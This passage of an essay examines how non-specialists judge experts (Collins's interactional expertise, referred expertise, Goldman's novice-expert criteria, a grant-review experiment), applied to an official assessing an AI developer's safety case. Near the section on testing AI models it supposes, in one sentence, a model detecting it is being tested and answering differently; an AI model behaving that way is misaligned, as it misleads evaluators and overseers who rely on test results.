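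If Barish was right, Spero's further research had no purpose. Collins asked whether the prototype had used power recycling, which sends escaping light back into the instrument so that more of it circulates. Barish said it had not. Collins then asked why LIGO would need it if the only difference was length. Barish explained that the longer arms needed more light to overcome shot noise, the random variation that comes from light arriving as separate photons. LIGO would therefore run in a configuration that the prototype team had not fully explored, so it differed from the prototype in more than scale. Collins asked whether some kinds of noise could depend on the configuration. "Of course," said Barish, but he called this "technical noise", which takes dull, hard work to remove, and not "fundamental noise", which would threaten the design. Collins answered that LIGO's previous director, Robbie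 Vogt, had reported unexpected noise whenever the configuration changed. Barish said this was technical noise too.

In an aside written for publication, Collins stopped just before his question about power recycling and challenged readers to work out what he would say next. Readers who had followed his explanations would see why Barish's point looked fatal to Spero's case. To find the reply, they would also have to know that LIGO would use power recycling, that the prototype had not, and that a change of configuration can bring new noise. Collins thought that a clear book makes readers feel they know as much as its author, and that this test would correct that feeling. An official who reads a developer's safety report and finds every step convincing may be in the same position.

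The exchange is good evidence that Collins could keep up with a leading physicist through several turns of an argument, but it is one conversation, with notes by one of the two participants. The doubts came from Spero, so Collins was pressing an insider's objection. Barish conceded that the noise might exist but not that it mattered. Collins fared worse later, when he tried to work out some principles of gravitational-wave data analysis himself and got into another heated argument with the physicists. He and Evans have since called that attempt futile and perhaps misguided.

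Collins was more successful with TAMA, a detector in Tokyo. It suffered from unexplained noise, and many physicists blamed stray light reflecting off the inside of the tubes that carry the beams. Collins's host told him that this was wrong, because people could knock or shake a tube without affecting the output. At a conference in Kyoto, LIGO's project manager, Gary Sanders, repeated the stray-light explanation to Collins, who talked him out of it by describing the test. Collins and Evans point out that Sanders had not shaken the tube, and that Collins cannot remember whether he had shaken it himself. To correct a senior member of the project on a point of physics, Collins, a sociologist, did not have to devise the test, but he did have to understand why it counted against Sanders's explanation.

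### Judgments that already rely on fluency

Collins and Evans think that science already depends on judges of this kind. People who review papers and grant applications have rarely done the exact work they are judging. Managers of large projects must choose between technologies they do not build, in ways that the scientists who do build them will respect. Outside science, some sports coaches never played the sport they coach, and criminologists can understand crime without committing it.

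These examples show that people constantly judge work they cannot do, but they are weaker evidence that people with no practical experience in a field judge it well. Someone who reviews a physics paper is usually a physicist with years of related work. Collins and Evans themselves say it is unclear whether project managers are special interactional experts or contributory experts using referred expertise. The coach who never played is a better example, because he lacks practical experience and his team's results give some check on his judgment.

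### Limits that Collins and Evans accept

Collins and Evans accept that this kind of fluency takes time to acquire. Sociologists who study scientists often spend a year or two among them, and Collins had spent nearly ten years among physicists by the time he passed for one in an Imitation Game. They also think that a person's command of the language would fade or become distorted if he stopped talking to practitioners, though they add that this idea needs testing. They call interactional expertise on its own parasitical, because it depends on other people who keep doing the work. The reviewer in American Scientist used the same word, and noted that Collins could neither perform the experiments nor work through the mathematics.

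Collins also denied that his fluency gave him a right to decide. In *Gravity's Shadow*, his 2004 book on the field, he wrote that LIGO would act on Barish's judgment about the noise and that Barish had to take responsibility for it, whereas nothing depended on Collins's own opinion. He wanted decisions about such specialised science to stay with the scientists at the centre of the dispute, who have already allowed for their uncertainties and have to live with the chance of being wrong.

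He allowed for a possible exception when the public has a stake. Suppose strong gravitational waves, combined with living near a power line, caused cancer. Collins and Evans think fluent outsiders could then reasonably have more influence, because scientists tend to play down their remaining doubts to get on with their work. The physicists would not change their minds about whether they had detected anything, but they might tell politicians that an uncertainty too small to justify more research for its own sake was large enough to justify caution when lives were at risk. On this model, the official's fluent adviser would find the doubts that a developer had passed over, and the official would still make the decision and answer for it.

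### Plaisance and Kennedy's wider definition

Plaisance and Kennedy (2014), in *A Pluralistic Approach to Interactional Expertise*, argue that Collins and Evans are wrong to treat the ability to pass for a practitioner as the mark of fluency. Their main example is the AIDS activists studied by the sociologist Steven Epstein. The activists learned the language of medical research and questioned the assumption that researchers must show a drug to be safe before doctors may prescribe it. They argued that, for patients with a fatal disease and no effective treatment, an experimental drug with serious side effects might be less harmful than no drug. Researchers changed their trials as a result. Yet Plaisance and Kennedy think the activists would probably have failed an Imitation Game, because they criticised the medical establishment and may not have talked like people with academic training.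 Collins had a doctorate and a university post, so he already had much in common with the physicists he imitated.

Plaisance and Kennedy want to return to a 2002 phrase that describes an interactional expert as someone who can "interact interestingly" with practitioners. They think outsiders are valuable because they see things differently, and that requiring them to sound like practitioners may exclude those who differ most. They still require an outsider to know the key concepts, speak the language and understand the community, and they agree that this takes immersion. Selinger and Mix (2004), in *On interactional expertise*, had made nearly the opposite complaint, that Collins had already weakened the concept by putting activists, sociologists, critics, journalists and some science administrators on the same level.

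The activists do not clearly show what talk alone can achieve. Plaisance and Kennedy note that several prominent ones already worked in related medical fields, and Epstein himself has said that the activists' fluency mattered less to their success than Collins and Evans suppose.

Collins and Evans reply that they never made passing the game a condition of having the expertise. They add that the phrase from 2002 described what a sociologist needs to study a science, which is less than a person needs to contribute to it. They call the looser version "interactional expertise lite" and worry that it would let in untested claims.

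Collins and Evans give the example of parents who believed that the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine had caused their children's autism. Some had seen the symptoms appear shortly after the injection, and no one had a greater stake in the question. They hold that neither fact gave the parents enough grasp of the technical discussion for their view of the cause to count against that of medical researchers. They also ask how anyone can know whether a campaigner speaks the researchers' language, since many campaigners wrongly believe that they do.

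Collins and Evans would set a minimum by asking how long a person has talked with the leading researchers and whether he knows, without being told, which publications they take seriously. For example, in 1996 Joseph Weber, who had claimed early detections of gravitational waves, published a paper linking them to bursts of gamma rays. A fluent outsider would know that physicists in the field ignored it.

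The disagreement is narrower than it looks, because Plaisance and Kennedy's requirement of immersion would also exclude most of the MMR parents. Collins and Evans have the stronger case on checking, since anyone who wants a hearing can claim to be interesting. But their own checks are not much easier for a layperson to use. He can find out how many years someone has spent among researchers, but this is only a rough guide to what the person learned. Perlman argues in *The Value of Interactional Expertise* that on either definition only a contributory expert can tell whether someone has the fluency, so laypeople have to go by the person's connections with practitioners. This is a problem for the official, because the engineers best able to vouch for his adviser may work for the company whose claims he wants to check, and they have little reason to speak well of an adviser who finds fault with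 their work.

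## The view that judging takes practice

Perlman argues that only people who do the work can tell whether an outsider has mastered their language. A stricter view holds that only those people can judge experts in their field, because judging takes contributory expertise. On this view, someone who has never treated a bad back can learn to repeat what surgeons say about slipped discs, but cannot reliably tell a sound recommendation from a poor one.

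Defenders of this view base their arguments on the human body, how people learn skilled work, and what happens at the frontier of research. Some of these arguments support stronger conclusions than others. If practice merely helps, the official deciding about the AI model should prefer an engineer to a fluent outsider when both are available. If practice is the quickest way to learn a field, an adviser who has talked with engineers for ten years may have caught up. The official must reject that adviser only if nothing can replace practice.

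### The body

Hubert Dreyfus held that people become experts by doing things with their bodies, whereas Collins holds that they become experts by joining a group. Dreyfus and his brother Stuart described five stages of skill, from beginners, who follow rules, to experts, who see at once what a situation calls for, often without being able to state a rule. Dreyfus thought that experts who try to explain themselves tend to fall back on the rules they learned as beginners. If he was right, a person who learns only from talk hears mainly rules that the best practitioners no longer use.

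Collins thinks this emphasis on practice comes from mistaking language for a set of formal statements. A surgeon may recite rules to a student, but two surgeons arguing over lunch about a difficult patient say things that those rules leave out, so an outsider at their table learns more than the student does.

The philosopher Evan Selinger made a more basic objection. In *On interactional expertise*, he and John Mix argued that Collins misunderstood what it means to have a body. In 2007, Selinger and Dreyfus debated Collins about Madeleine, the severely disabled woman whose fluency he had cited. According to Collins and Evans, the philosophers thought it crucial that she had a body with a sense of front and back. On this view, she could use some bodily experience to understand what other people told her, so her fluency does not show that talk can teach concepts to someone without such experience.

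Neuroscience gives the philosophers some support. Schilhab writes in *Levels of immersion and embodiment* that understanding a concept seems to involve partly re-enacting perceptual experience. But Schilhab points out that people master many concepts, such as unicorns, the ice ages and the Big Bang, without any first-hand experience.

Collins replies, as he does about the talking lion, that an individual can learn a language without the kind of body that shaped it. He had also defended the bolder "minimal embodiment thesis", that an individual needs only enough of a body to process speech. In 2016 Collins and Evans were willing to give up Madeleine as evidence for that thesis, but they asked what would stop her, given enough conversations with physicists, from extrapolating from her own experience to gravitational-wave physics.

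Dreyfus and Selinger could answer that extrapolation becomes less reliable the further it goes from a person's own experience. A woman who has been carried by others may have a fair idea of what walking is like, but a much poorer idea of whether a knee will bear weight after an operation. That is plausible, but Collins and Evans complain that their critics have no developed account of extrapolation, and without one it is hard to say where extrapolation fails.

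Even if Dreyfus and Selinger are completely right, their argument does little to exclude the official's adviser. It would show that understanding a practice requires a body and some dealings with the physical world, which every human adviser has, but not that a person must have held a scalpel to judge a surgeon. The argument matters more when the would-be judge is a computer, Dreyfus's original target, but the fluency of present language models has made it harder to defend in that case.

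### A nickel plant in Brazil

Rodrigo Ribeiro, who wrote his doctorate under Collins and Evans and later spent a year with Dreyfus at Berkeley, bases his objection on watching people learn industrial work. He distinguishes three ways of being immersed in a field: talking with practitioners, talking with them while close enough to see the work, and doing the work. *Levels of immersion, tacit knowledge and expertise* (Ribeiro 2013) applies this scheme to novices training to run a large nickel plant in Brazil. The novices had several kinds of opportunity to learn, and Ribeiro compared the scheme's predictions with their own accounts. He also drew on the experience of the expert who ran the training programme and had designed two earlier ones in the nickel industry. He concluded that the scheme helps people design training and pinpoint what someone who has learned only through talk can do.

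Ribeiro and Francisco Lima later used the scheme against Collins and Evans, arguing that the type of immersion people undergo determines what they can do and understand. Their evidence included trainees who reported that it helped to visit the site where they would work, and translators who felt that getting close to the work had helped them become fluent. They also claimed that there was no example of anyone learning a field's language from talk alone, and Collins himself had spent years in and around the laboratories.

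The lack of examples is a serious difficulty for Collins and Evans, because it means their best-known fluent outsiders are not evidence that talk was enough. They answer that Ribeiro and Lima left out the Imitation Games in which people blind since early childhood posed as sighted. They concede that this experiment may not be perfect, but a blind person cannot have learned about tennis by watching it.

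Collins and Evans reply to the field cases mainly by arguing that practice mostly gives people access to talk. Trainees who work alongside skilled operators also talk with them more, so Collins and Evans would expect them to understand more even if the work itself taught them nothing. They want researchers to start from this assumption and try to prove it wrong. They add that nobody designed the training programme to make people fluent through conversation alone, so we cannot tell what longer and more intensive talk would have achieved.

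A better test would compare two groups who had talked with practitioners for equally long, only one of which had also done the work. The nickel plant case does not provide that comparison, and a trainee's report that a visit helped does not measure how well he judges other people's work. The field cases do show that practice helps, and they make it likely that practice is the quickest way to learn. Collins and Evans agree with both points, and say that a sociologist who could work with the people he was studying would be a fool not to.

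Collins and Evans are more sceptical about what a person learns just by being near the work. A visitor to a gravitational-wave detector sees miles of concrete covers, steel tubes that run into sealed domes, and a control room full of displays, most of which Collins himself does not understand. None of this shows how the machine detects a wave. They also recall that laser scientists who felt obliged to let competitors see a working laser were very careful about what they said, which suggests the scientists thought their words could give away more than the sight of the machine. But the visitors who noticed the frame that held the capacitor did learn something by looking, so what a visitor learns depends a good deal on whether the important part is visible.

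Collins and Evans's best example is Francis Halzen, the director of IceCube, a $270 million experiment that uses a cubic kilometre of ice at the South Pole to detect particles called neutrinos. Halzen had never been to the South Pole. He often visited the laboratory in Wisconsin where engineers built the components, but he told Collins that he went because he had to talk to them. He is a theoretician and had no special skill in their work.

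Collins and Evans admit that this anecdote may not be decisive. It also concerns being near the work, while the strict view is about doing it. Someone who learns nothing from standing outside a sealed dome might learn a great deal from a year of adjusting the equipment inside. Neither Ribeiro and Lima nor Collins and Evans have shown whether conversation could make up for that year.

### Before anyone has the words

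Practice is hardest to replace where practitioners do something they cannot yet explain. *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* (Collins and Thorne, 2026) returns to the lasers that Collins studied in the 1970s. The person who first mounted the capacitor in a frame near the electrode was probably thinking about inductance, but newcomers could copy the frame without knowing the reason, because everyone around them used it. Scientists did not widely explain the frame in terms of inductance until later. Before then, an outsider who asked the builders to justify their design might never have heard that reason.

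Scientists can eventually put this kind of knowledge into words. Collins and Thorne add that more of it keeps appearing as long as a science advances, so some of it is always still unexplained. An explanation that comes in ten years doesn't help a judge who has to decide now.

Researchers discuss new work before it appears in print, so someone who talks with them learns things that a reader of journals cannot. But researchers can only pass on what they have noticed. *Virtual diversity*, a paper on science and the wider culture, defends the claim that in principle anyone can become fluent in any human group's language. One of its conditions is that the group must have a rich language for the skill in question. The paper in effect concedes that people cannot learn a skill through conversation if nobody can yet talk about it.

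Practitioners do not always judge well at the frontier either. Their practice helps them judge most when the result is easy to see. The laser builders could see whether their own machine worked, but those who had only copied the frame could not have said whether a different design would work. The physicists who built the early gravitational-wave detectors had extensive practice, yet they disagreed about which detectors worked.

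The most awkward episode for defenders of fluency is Collins's attempt at data analysis, the work of deciding whether a mark in a detector's output is a wave or noise. Collins and Evans later called the attempt futile. Collins recounted it in the enlarged edition of *Gravity's Ghost and Big Dog* (2013).

In his argument with Barry Barish about noise, he had pressed another physicist's doubt and could follow the answers in words. Data analysis rests on mathematics, and there he had to reason on his own. He had passed the Imitation Game as a gravitational-wave physicist, but it excluded mathematical questions, so passing it was no evidence that he could do this kind of reasoning.

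Collins failed at doing physics, which he had never claimed he could do, but he also judged the physicists to be wrong, and he and Evans later made no attempt to defend that judgment. A defender of fluency therefore cannot easily dismiss the episode as irrelevant to whether he could judge physics. It suggests that a fluent outsider may not notice when a question goes beyond what he has learned from conversation. But it is a single case, and it does not show whether Collins needed practice in data analysis or just more mathematics.

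In 2026 Collins named another thing he had lacked, an apprenticeship in physics as a whole before he joined the gravitational-wave physicists. He and Thorne imagine placing a language model among these physicists to learn from their conversation, as Collins had over 45 years, and conclude that it would lack this apprenticeship too. Physicists serve it in the years up to the doctorate, when they absorb the assumptions of their discipline and learn which journals to read. Collins and Thorne think that learning from talk requires this kind of ordered exposure.

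This is a considerable concession from Collins, who had proposed that talk alone could in principle make a person indistinguishable from a practitioner. Halzen had no special skill in building his own detector, but he was a trained physicist. His case and Collins's suggest that a judge may need a grounding in the wider discipline, but not experience of the particular work. Whether carefully ordered conversation could supply that grounding remains open, so the remark does not establish that practice is irreplaceable.

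### Work that no human can do

Defenders of the strict view also have to say how similar the judge's practice must be to the work he judges. If he must have done exactly the same work, most scientists cannot judge most of the work in their own discipline. Collins and Evans point out that specialists regularly criticise competitors' work without taking part in it, and that nobody has time to visit every laboratory, let alone work there. The patient's surgeon could not assess the rehabilitation clinic's exercise programme either. The view is more believable if related practice is enough, but then its defenders have to explain what counts as related.

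On the strict view, a full judge must be able to do the work, so no human can fully judge an AI system whose work is beyond any human. Suppose a model finds software flaws that no engineer could have found. An engineer can check each reported flaw by making the program fail, so she can judge those reports well. She can't tell in the same way whether the model missed other flaws, because she would have to search as well as it does. The patient who doubts her surgeon can look for another surgeon, but the engineer has no human colleague to ask. She could ask a second AI system that is capable of the work, but no human could fully judge that system either.

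The view that fluency is enough may also face this problem. According to *Virtual diversity*, an outsider needs a group that has a rich language for its skill and is willing to let him join its conversations. Surgeons and physicists form such groups, but an AI system may work without any community whose talk a person could learn. The system may explain itself in ordinary language, and a person could become fluent in those explanations, but she would still need another way to check whether they describe what the system does.

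If related practice is enough, an engineer who does a simpler version of the same work could judge part of what the system does. How much the engineer could judge depends on how far skill gained on problems people can solve carries over to problems they cannot.

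## The view that experience in another field carries over

Directors of large physics projects make technical decisions about sciences to which they have never contributed, so they have to rely on experience in related fields. After interviews with two such directors, Collins and Sanders (2007), in *They give you the keys and say 'drive it!'*, concluded that managers can do this seemingly impossible job because they combine fluency in the new field with referred expertise from an old one.

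Collins's co-author, Gary Sanders, was a manager of this kind. He was the LIGO project manager whom Collins talked out of the stray-light explanation in Kyoto, so he had lost an argument to a fluent outsider.

### From particle physics to LIGO

Sanders trained as a particle physicist. In the early 1990s he and Barry Barish were building a detector for the Superconducting Super Collider, an American particle accelerator that Congress cancelled in 1993. LIGO's director, Robbie Vogt, lost his post early in 1994 after falling out with the National Science Foundation. Barish took over and brought in Sanders. Sanders described what followed in *Gary H. Sanders* (Cohen, 1998), an oral history for the archives of Caltech, which ran LIGO with MIT.

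Barish had refused to lead the project until he could examine and change its cost estimate, schedule and technical design. He and Sanders spent about half a year on this, altered the design, and altered it again later. Above all, the engineers had asked Sanders to make a decision whenever they brought him something that was ready for one. They felt that Vogt had agonised too long.

Much of Sanders's contribution was knowledge of how big projects go wrong. He thought that the physicist Ron Drever had probably contributed more of LIGO's techniques than anyone else, but that Drever could not stop perfecting a design and let people build it. A manager can know that a team must stop improving its design at some point without understanding interferometers. Choosing that point is harder, because the manager has to know which of the remaining doubts could make the machine fail. Barish and Collins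 were arguing about this when they discussed noise.

Sanders also brought to LIGO the particle physicists' habit of working in large, open collaborations. LIGO's staff used to ask him whether they were allowed to talk to a visitor from another university, and he wanted every technical document on the web. Some members of VIRGO, the French and Italian detector project, regarded LIGO as a competitor. After a heated discussion at a conference in Aspen in 1995, the groups agreed to record their data in a common format so that they could combine it later if they chose. According to CERN Courier, LIGO already had plenty of people who knew physics and interferometers but needed to strengthen its engineering and project management.

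He had more trouble with people who did not share his background. He had worked at national laboratories, but LIGO was on a campus, where scientists expected to follow their curiosity from day to day. About twenty of the original thirty or forty members left, including Bob Spero, whose doubts about noise Collins later raised with Barish. Sanders told Cohen that he and Barish never quite worked out how to run the project successfully while keeping those people feeling productive.

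LIGO detected gravitational waves in 2015, but it is hard to tell how much experience in particle physics contributed to that success. Hundreds of people worked on the detectors, and the account of what the managers contributed comes largely from managers. Sanders also recalled misjudging an experiment in his own field, where he needed no referred expertise. As a young physicist he turned down a place on it because it seemed to be more of the same, and it won a Nobel Prize.

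### Why the concept was split

Between the two physics projects, Sanders spent eight months leading some twenty-five people, including doctors, physiologists and ethicists, in an investigation of the Los Alamos laboratory. News had come out about wartime experiments in which researchers injected people with plutonium, and the laboratory's director had asked him to find out what the laboratory had done. He told Cohen that he knew nothing about biology. He did not need to learn much, because his task was to organise specialists and get an answer from them, whereas at LIGO he had to discuss the physics.

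Referred expertise originally covered two skills that Collins and colleagues later separated. Only one of them, technical referred expertise, requires fluency in the new field. For example, a physicist who knows how to keep a vacuum in an accelerator can help with LIGO's long steel tubes, but she has to learn how stray gas would affect gravitational-wave measurements before she can say how good the vacuum must be.

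Referred discrimination needs no such fluency. A manager who has it discounts the claims of scientists who champion an approach, but according to Collins and colleagues he also knows when not to. Experience of people alone does not easily explain how he knows this. Champions are sometimes right that their rivals' ideas will fail. A manager who knows only how champions talk can trust all of them a little less, but this does not help him choose between two who are equally insistent. For that he needs their track records or some understanding of the dispute, which would mean he has begun to acquire fluency.

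Collins and colleagues also distinguish both skills from what they call a deliverable. For example, a mathematician may solve equations for a laboratory without knowing what they are for. The scientists who asked for the solution have to understand enough of her work to use it, and they are responsible for how it fits with their own.

### A physicist or a sociologist as referee

Collins and Evans claimed that scientists have little authority outside their narrow specialisms. A reviewer of their 2007 book, writing in Physics World, replied that this could be true only if referred expertise were worthless, and complained that they had left the idea undeveloped. He argued that a professional physicist from a different field would referee a technical paper on gravitational waves better than a sociologist who could pass for a specialist in conversation. He thought the physicist's knowledge of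 basic physics and general skills in mathematics, instruments and handling data would count for more than a qualitative sense of what the specialists considered important. Collins and Evans had also suggested that many physicists can manage without mathematics, but an experimental gravitational-wave physicist told the reviewer that it was central to the work.

Collins and Evans answer that a judge can learn what they need from the specialists' own talk, including which ideas the specialists have stopped believing, and that a physicist from another field has not heard that talk. In 2015 Collins ran a small test that bears on the dispute, reported in Collins (2016), *An ‘Imitation Game’ concerning gravitational wave physics*. A gravitational-wave physicist set eight technical questions, such as what an underground detector would gain from its location. Collins answered them, as did three gravitational-wave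 physicists, three astronomers and astrophysicists from the same department, and two social scientists who knew his work. Markers who did not know who had written which answer gave each one from one to four points, for a maximum total of 32. The markers were Collins and four other gravitational-wave physicists. Later he also asked two physicists from a university where gravitational waves were not a central concern to mark the answers.

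| Who answered | Marks from four gravitational-wave physicists | Marks from outside physicist A | Marks from outside physicist B | Marks from Collins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 25 | 19 | 23 |
| Astronomers and astrophysicists | 19 | 18 | 18 | 13 |
| Social scientists | 17 | 18 | 19 | 11 |
| Collins | 25 | 19 | 17 | 28 |

The specialists gave Collins almost as many points as they gave their own colleagues, and gave the astronomers hardly more than the social scientists. Yet the best of the astronomers had attended seminars by gravitational-wave physicists and read papers in the field for review committees. The reviewer could fairly object that a referee does not have to produce answers, and has time to check the reasoning in the paper.

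Marking is closer to refereeing, and the outside physicists did poorly at it overall. One gave everyone about the same mark. The other clearly preferred the specialists' answers to everyone else's, including Collins's, which the specialists themselves had rated highly. Collins found this puzzling and suggested style as a possible reason. The physicist may instead have noticed something the specialists missed.

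Collins marked the specialists ten points higher than the astronomers, but he marked himself higher still. On the question about going underground, he thought that he was right and the physicists were wrong. He was thinking of the tiny changes in gravity that occur when wind alters the density of the air near the mirrors, which a shallow tunnel would reduce. Physicists had held that view ten years earlier, but they had since concluded that ripples in the ground were the serious problem, that escaping them would mean going much deeper, and that there were other ways to compensate. As a referee, Collins would have marked down a correct answer because he had spent too little time with the field to hear that its view had changed.

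The samples are tiny, and Collins, who ran the test, had a stake in the result. The test supports one of his claims, that knowing general physics is a poor substitute for knowing what specialists currently think. But none of the questions required a worked calculation, and the reviewer's position is stronger when a paper's argument is mathematical. Collins's failed attempt at data analysis also supports the reviewer.

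### Grant proposals and distant reviewers

Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, tested on a much larger scale how reviewers' distance from a subject affects their verdicts. They took over the first stage of a grant competition at an American medical school. The competition asked for new ideas about endocrine (hormone-related) disease and drew 150 short proposals, which they recruited 142 of the school's researchers to score. Some had published on the disease, some had only written papers with people who had, and some had no connection with it. All were accomplished, with an average of 101 publications.

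Each reviewer scored fifteen randomly assigned proposals from 1 to 10 for likely impact, which produced 2,130 scores. Reviewers did not know who wrote the proposals or who else was scoring them, and applicants did not know who their reviewers were. Boudreau and colleagues measured distance by comparing the subject keywords a librarian assigned to each proposal with those on the reviewer's own papers.

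Reviewers who had never published on the disease gave scores 0.37 points higher on average. On the keyword measure, the most distant reviewers scored a proposal about one point higher than the closest ones. That gap is large, because the standard deviation of scores was only 1.7 points after the researchers adjusted for differences between proposals and for reviewers' general severity. If only the closest reviewers' scores had counted, proposals would have moved more than thirty places in the ranking on average.

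Boudreau and colleagues think reviewers who know a proposal's subject well score it more harshly because they find more of its problems. An idea's merits are often obvious to any competent scientist, but the reasons it will not work are less so. If that is right, outside experience carries over well enough to appreciate a proposal but not to find its faults. The study had no independent measure of quality, so it could not directly confirm that the harsher scores were more accurate.

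A reviewer who is close to the work may also have an interest in it. Boudreau and colleagues cite evidence that committees at the US National Institutes of Health, where reviewers know who the applicants are, favoured researchers close to them. A high score from such a reviewer may reflect his knowledge of the research or his feelings about the applicant, and the score alone does not show which. Concealing the names in the medical school experiment kept reviewers from favouring friends, though a reviewer could still have marked down work that competed with his own. Boudreau and colleagues doubt that rivalry explains the low scores, partly because a reviewer protecting his own work should also have been hard on familiar ideas, but reviewers gave the lowest scores to the most novel proposals.

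Boudreau and colleagues measured a proposal's novelty by how many pairs of its keywords had never appeared together in the medical literature. Among 689 of the scores, the most novel proposals received about 2.7 points less than the least novel, other things being equal, and most of the drop came in the most novel fifth. The drop did not differ between close and distant reviewers. The researchers could not rule out that the most novel ideas were worse. But they also point to earlier research in which experts' judgment declined sharply outside the area where they had learned it, sometimes to the point that simple statistical formulas did better.

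The experiment compared only practising researchers, not fluent outsiders like Collins, so it does not show whether such an outsider would have found the faults that the distant researchers missed.

### Testing AI models

Advanced AI models are so new that the people who test them mostly learned their methods in other fields. Security engineers are used to looking for inputs the designer did not expect. Psychometricians, who design and check tests of human abilities, ask whether a test measures the ability it is named for and whether a second attempt would give the same result. Biologists can tell whether a model's laboratory advice would work.

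If a biologist only marks a model's answers, somebody else has to decide what her marks mean for safety. If she concludes that the model could not help an amateur to do something dangerous, she is also making a claim about how it would respond to other questions, perhaps with other tools. Supporting that claim takes technical referred expertise, because she needs to know how much a model's answers vary with the wording of a question and how testers bring out abilities that don't show up when they ask a plain question.

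A psychometrician can ask the same questions about a model as about a person, but some of her assumptions may not hold. People who can solve a hard arithmetic problem can nearly always solve an easy one, so a good score on the hard part of a test is evidence that they would do well on the rest. A language model can solve the hard problem and fail the easy one. Its training text may also have included the test questions. If she has never worked with models, she may interpret a model's high score as she would a person's.

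The medical school results give the official a reason to be careful with advisers who are new to AI. If distance from the subject has the same effect in AI, which the experiment did not test, these advisers will be too easily satisfied by a company's safety document. But the people who know the subject best may work for the company, and the finding that close reviewers are harsh comes from reviewers judging strangers, so it may not apply to employees judging their own company's work.

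Referred discrimination is still useful in dealing with the company's staff, because the official who once certified aircraft has already dealt with people who champion an approach. He can expect some overselling, and he can ask the inventor of a safety method what went wrong the last time someone tried it, but the answer won't tell him whether the method works.

It is much less clear that he can use the same skill on the model. A manager discounts a scientist's confidence because he knows that scientists who have spent years on an idea and need money to continue tend to be overconfident. Those reasons don't apply to a model. It can still sound like a scientist overselling his work, because it learned from human writing, and its developers' training may make it sound more or less sure than its accuracy warrants. An official who discounts a model's confidence as he would a scientist's may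 therefore discount it far too much or far too little.

Judgments of this kind also depend on knowing the individual. When Sanders was deciding whether to join LIGO, a programme officer at the National Science Foundation told him that the agency wanted the project to succeed, and he believed it because he had known the man since 1971. When Collins read the physicists' emails in the two days after their first detection, he had trouble deciding how seriously to take messages from people he didn't know. Of the 45 people who wrote the emails he kept, he roughly knew 20, and he estimated that a few years earlier he would have known 40.

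Someone who has used one model for months may learn its weaknesses in a similar way, but that is knowledge of the model, not of people, and it may be out of date when the company releases the next version. A tester has one advantage over a manager, who could not ask a physicist the same question a thousand times in different words and count the answers, as she can with a model. Experience of running experiments prepares her for this work better than experience of managing scientists, though it will mislead her if the model can detect that it is being tested and answers differently.

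## The view that outward signs are enough

A juror who did not see a crime can still judge between two eyewitnesses who disagree about it by asking whether each was at the scene and has good eyesight. He needs no opinion of his own about who did it. Goldman uses this comparison to ask whether a novice can judge a surgeon or an engineer in much the same way. If so, the official deciding about the AI model would not need the engineers' language, practice in their work or experience in a related field.

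Some philosophers, including Tyler Burge and Richard Foley, think a hearer may believe what anyone tells him unless he has a reason not to. Goldman points out that this principle doesn't help someone whose experts contradict each other, and that what a hearer learns about a speaker can outweigh it. A man sitting in a parked car with his eyes closed hears somebody describing the passing traffic and believes the description. If he opens his eyes and sees that the speaker is wearing a blindfold, he can tell without looking at the traffic that he should stop believing it.

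### Five kinds of evidence

Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that a novice might have for trusting one expert over another. They differ in how much of the subject the novice has to understand.

| Evidence | What the novice looks at | Grasp of the subject needed |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments | How each expert supports a view and answers the other | A great deal to weigh the reasons, less to watch the exchange |
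| Agreement | How many other experts take each side | None to count them, but the novice must know how they formed their opinions |
| Appraisals by "meta-experts" | Ratings, degrees, licences | None |
| Interests and biases | Who gains from each answer | None where money is involved, more where a whole field shares a bias |
| Track record | Whether past answers were right | None, if the results are plain to see |

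A novice can seldom be justified in accepting an expert's argument directly, because he would need good grounds for believing its premises. But he can learn something from how two experts debate. Suppose the surgeon has a reply to every point the rehabilitation physician makes, and the physician has no reply to the surgeon's points. The patient cannot tell whether the replies are correct, but she may reasonably infer that the surgeon knows more. Goldman calls this kind of advantage dialectical superiority and treats it as an inconclusive sign of expertise.

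He puts less weight on how quickly and smoothly an expert answers, since skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can do so without knowing more. He cites the legal scholar Scott Brewer, who warned that demeanour is least trustworthy where people pay well for it, as they do in lawsuits. Collins, Evans and Weinel think everyday judgments of demeanour are too unreliable to count at all. Even judging dialectical superiority takes some understanding, because the patient has to notice when a confident reply has not answered the objection.

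Goldman regards credentials as a form of agreement. Established specialists grant a degree when they are satisfied that the student has mastered the methods and facts they consider fundamental, so the degree is worth only as much as their judgment. He mentions Robyn Dawes's critique of the mental health professions, which argued that their expertise was doubtful despite their many credentials.

### The arithmetic of agreement

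When eight out of ten surgeons recommend an operation, whether their agreement settles the question depends on how they came to agree, though a patient who learns of it will probably feel that the question is settled.

Suppose each expert is right 80 percent of the time on a yes-or-no question, whichever answer is true. An expert then says yes with probability 0.8 if the answer is yes and 0.2 if it is no, so one expert's yes multiplies the odds on yes by 0.8/0.2, or 4. Someone who began with even odds should now be 80 percent confident. If a second expert independently reaches the same answer, the odds rise to 16 to 1, or about 94 percent confidence.

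Goldman's general rule covers experts who are not independent. Let H be the claim, and let X and Y stand for the first and second experts' endorsing it. Then:

P(X and Y | H) / P(X and Y | not H) = [P(X | H) / P(X | not H)] × [P(Y | X and H) / P(Y | X and not H)]

The first bracket is the value of the first endorsement, which is 4 in the example. The second bracket is the factor by which the second expert's endorsement changes the odds. If she copies the first expert, she endorses whatever he endorses, true or false, so both probabilities in that bracket are 1 and the odds don't change. Goldman imagines a guru whose disciples believe whatever he believes. By this rule, a guru and a thousand disciples multiply the odds by 4, while three independent dissenters divide them by 64.

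Even if the second expert repeats the first expert's view only 40 percent of the time, she adds nothing if she does so equally often when it is true and when it is false. Goldman holds that her agreement counts as further evidence only if she is more likely to agree with the first expert when he is right than when he is wrong. Partial independence is enough to meet this condition. Suppose that she copies him half the time and otherwise judges for herself with 80 percent accuracy. She then agrees with him 90 percent of the time when he is right and 60 percent when he is wrong, so her agreement multiplies the odds by 1.5. Together the two experts multiply the odds by 6, well short of the 16 they would give if they were fully independent.

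An expert can meet the condition by running her own experiment, or by listening to the first expert's reasons, thinking of objections he had not considered, and finding that they fail. The novice has to know that she did something like this, which is harder to find out than how many experts are on each side. People who work in one field often share teachers and sources even when they have never spoken to each other.

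Goldman thinks that numbers may settle the matter when nearly all the other experts are on one side, but that this is rare. When the numbers are closer, a smaller group that is more reliable and more independent can outweigh a larger one. He says he would not advise a novice to prefer creationists to evolutionary scientists even if creationists outnumbered them.

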